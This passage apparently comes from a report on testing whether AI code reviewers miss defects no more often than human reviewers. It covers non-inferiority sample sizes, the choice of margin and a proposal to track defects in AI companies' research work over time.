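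A non-inferiority test avoids this mistake. Before collecting data, the company chooses a margin, the largest increase in the miss rate it would tolerate. The AI passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates lies below that margin. The test has a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, so an AI that is truly worse by the full margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

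For miss rates near 40% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the number of defects needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 0.10² = 376.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that an AI exactly as good as the people would pass four times out of five. With 376 defects in each group, the AI passes if it misses up to about 3 percentage points more than people do in the sample. Other choices need different numbers:

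| Miss rate | Margin | Defects in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | About 376 |
| 40% | 5 points | About 1,505 |
| 20% | 10 points | About 251 |
| 20% | 5 points | About 1,004 |

If people miss 20% of severe defects, a separate test for severe defects with a 10-point margin needs about 251 of them. If only one defect in ten is severe, the company would have to collect about 2,500 defects to get that many, or seed severe ones.

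These figures hold only if the two groups' results are independent. If people and the AI review the same defects and tend to miss the same ones, fewer defects are needed. For example, if both have a 40% miss rate and the AI misses 70% of what people miss, they will differ on only 24% of defects, and about 188 defects are enough. But each person's results also tend to be similar across defects, which increases the number needed. If each engineer reviews ten defects and the correlation between results from the same engineer is 0.1, the 376 becomes about 714. It is therefore better to have many reviewers check a few defects each than to have two or three colleagues check many.

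The company also needs sound changes. Showing that false alarm rates near 10% are within 5 percentage points of each other takes about 564 sound changes in each group. Adding 376 changes with one defect each makes 940 reviews per group. At 30 minutes each, the human half of the test would take 470 hours, almost exactly as long as the 45 scientists took to judge reviews of research papers. Divided among the 802 developers at the company that He and colleagues studied, that would be about 35 minutes each. Establishing which changes are faulty would take further work.

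In such a test, 40% of the changes are faulty, which may keep reviewers more alert than they are at work. At a realistic share of 5%, the test would need more than 7,500 changes to include 376 faulty ones. A company could instead spread seeded defects thinly through ordinary reviews over several months and remove them before release. This would give more realistic miss rates but take longer.

Statistics can't determine the margin, because it depends on how much risk a company will accept. If 20% of changes are faulty, a 10-point rise in the miss rate, from 40% to 50%, means that 10 faulty changes get through in every 100 changes reviewed, instead of 8. A company that wouldn't accept 25% more escaped faults needs a smaller margin and a larger test. It should also compare each new AI reviewer with people, not with the previous AI. Otherwise, with a 10-point margin, each one could be almost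 10 points worse than the last and still pass, and after three replacements a 40% miss rate could approach 70%.

### Recording when defects turn up

A company can also learn from its normal work after it has chosen a reviewer. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which AI companies track defects in what AI systems produce for their research. A company would randomly sample pull requests, analyses of experiments, and logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each one, it would record whether a person reviewed the work, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record every defect, its severity, and whether it came to light during review, before production or afterward. Then it would report the share of work with defects and how long they took to find, broken down by severity.

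This would supply much of what the published records lack. Tracking by severity would also show whether a reviewer catches minor faults but misses serious ones.

This measure would still understate how many defects review misses. Suppose review finds 60 defects in a sample, later checks find 25 before production, and users find 15 within three months. Review appears to have caught 60% of the defects. If users have found 35 in total by the end of the year, the figure drops to 50%, although the review has not changed. Companies should therefore compare groups of changes at the same age. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, in which case AI-written work would look sounder than it is.

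They also warn that companies may define defects and reviews differently, with one counting a quick glance as a review and another counting only a detailed audit. They rate this measure as the most demanding of their proposals for tracking oversight and expect companies to be wary of publishing results that reveal weak oversight.

Even within one company, simply comparing kinds of review could mislead, because teams usually review risky changes most closely. The company could avoid this by randomly assigning some routine changes to human review, AI review or both, then recording the defects that turn up in each group over the following year.
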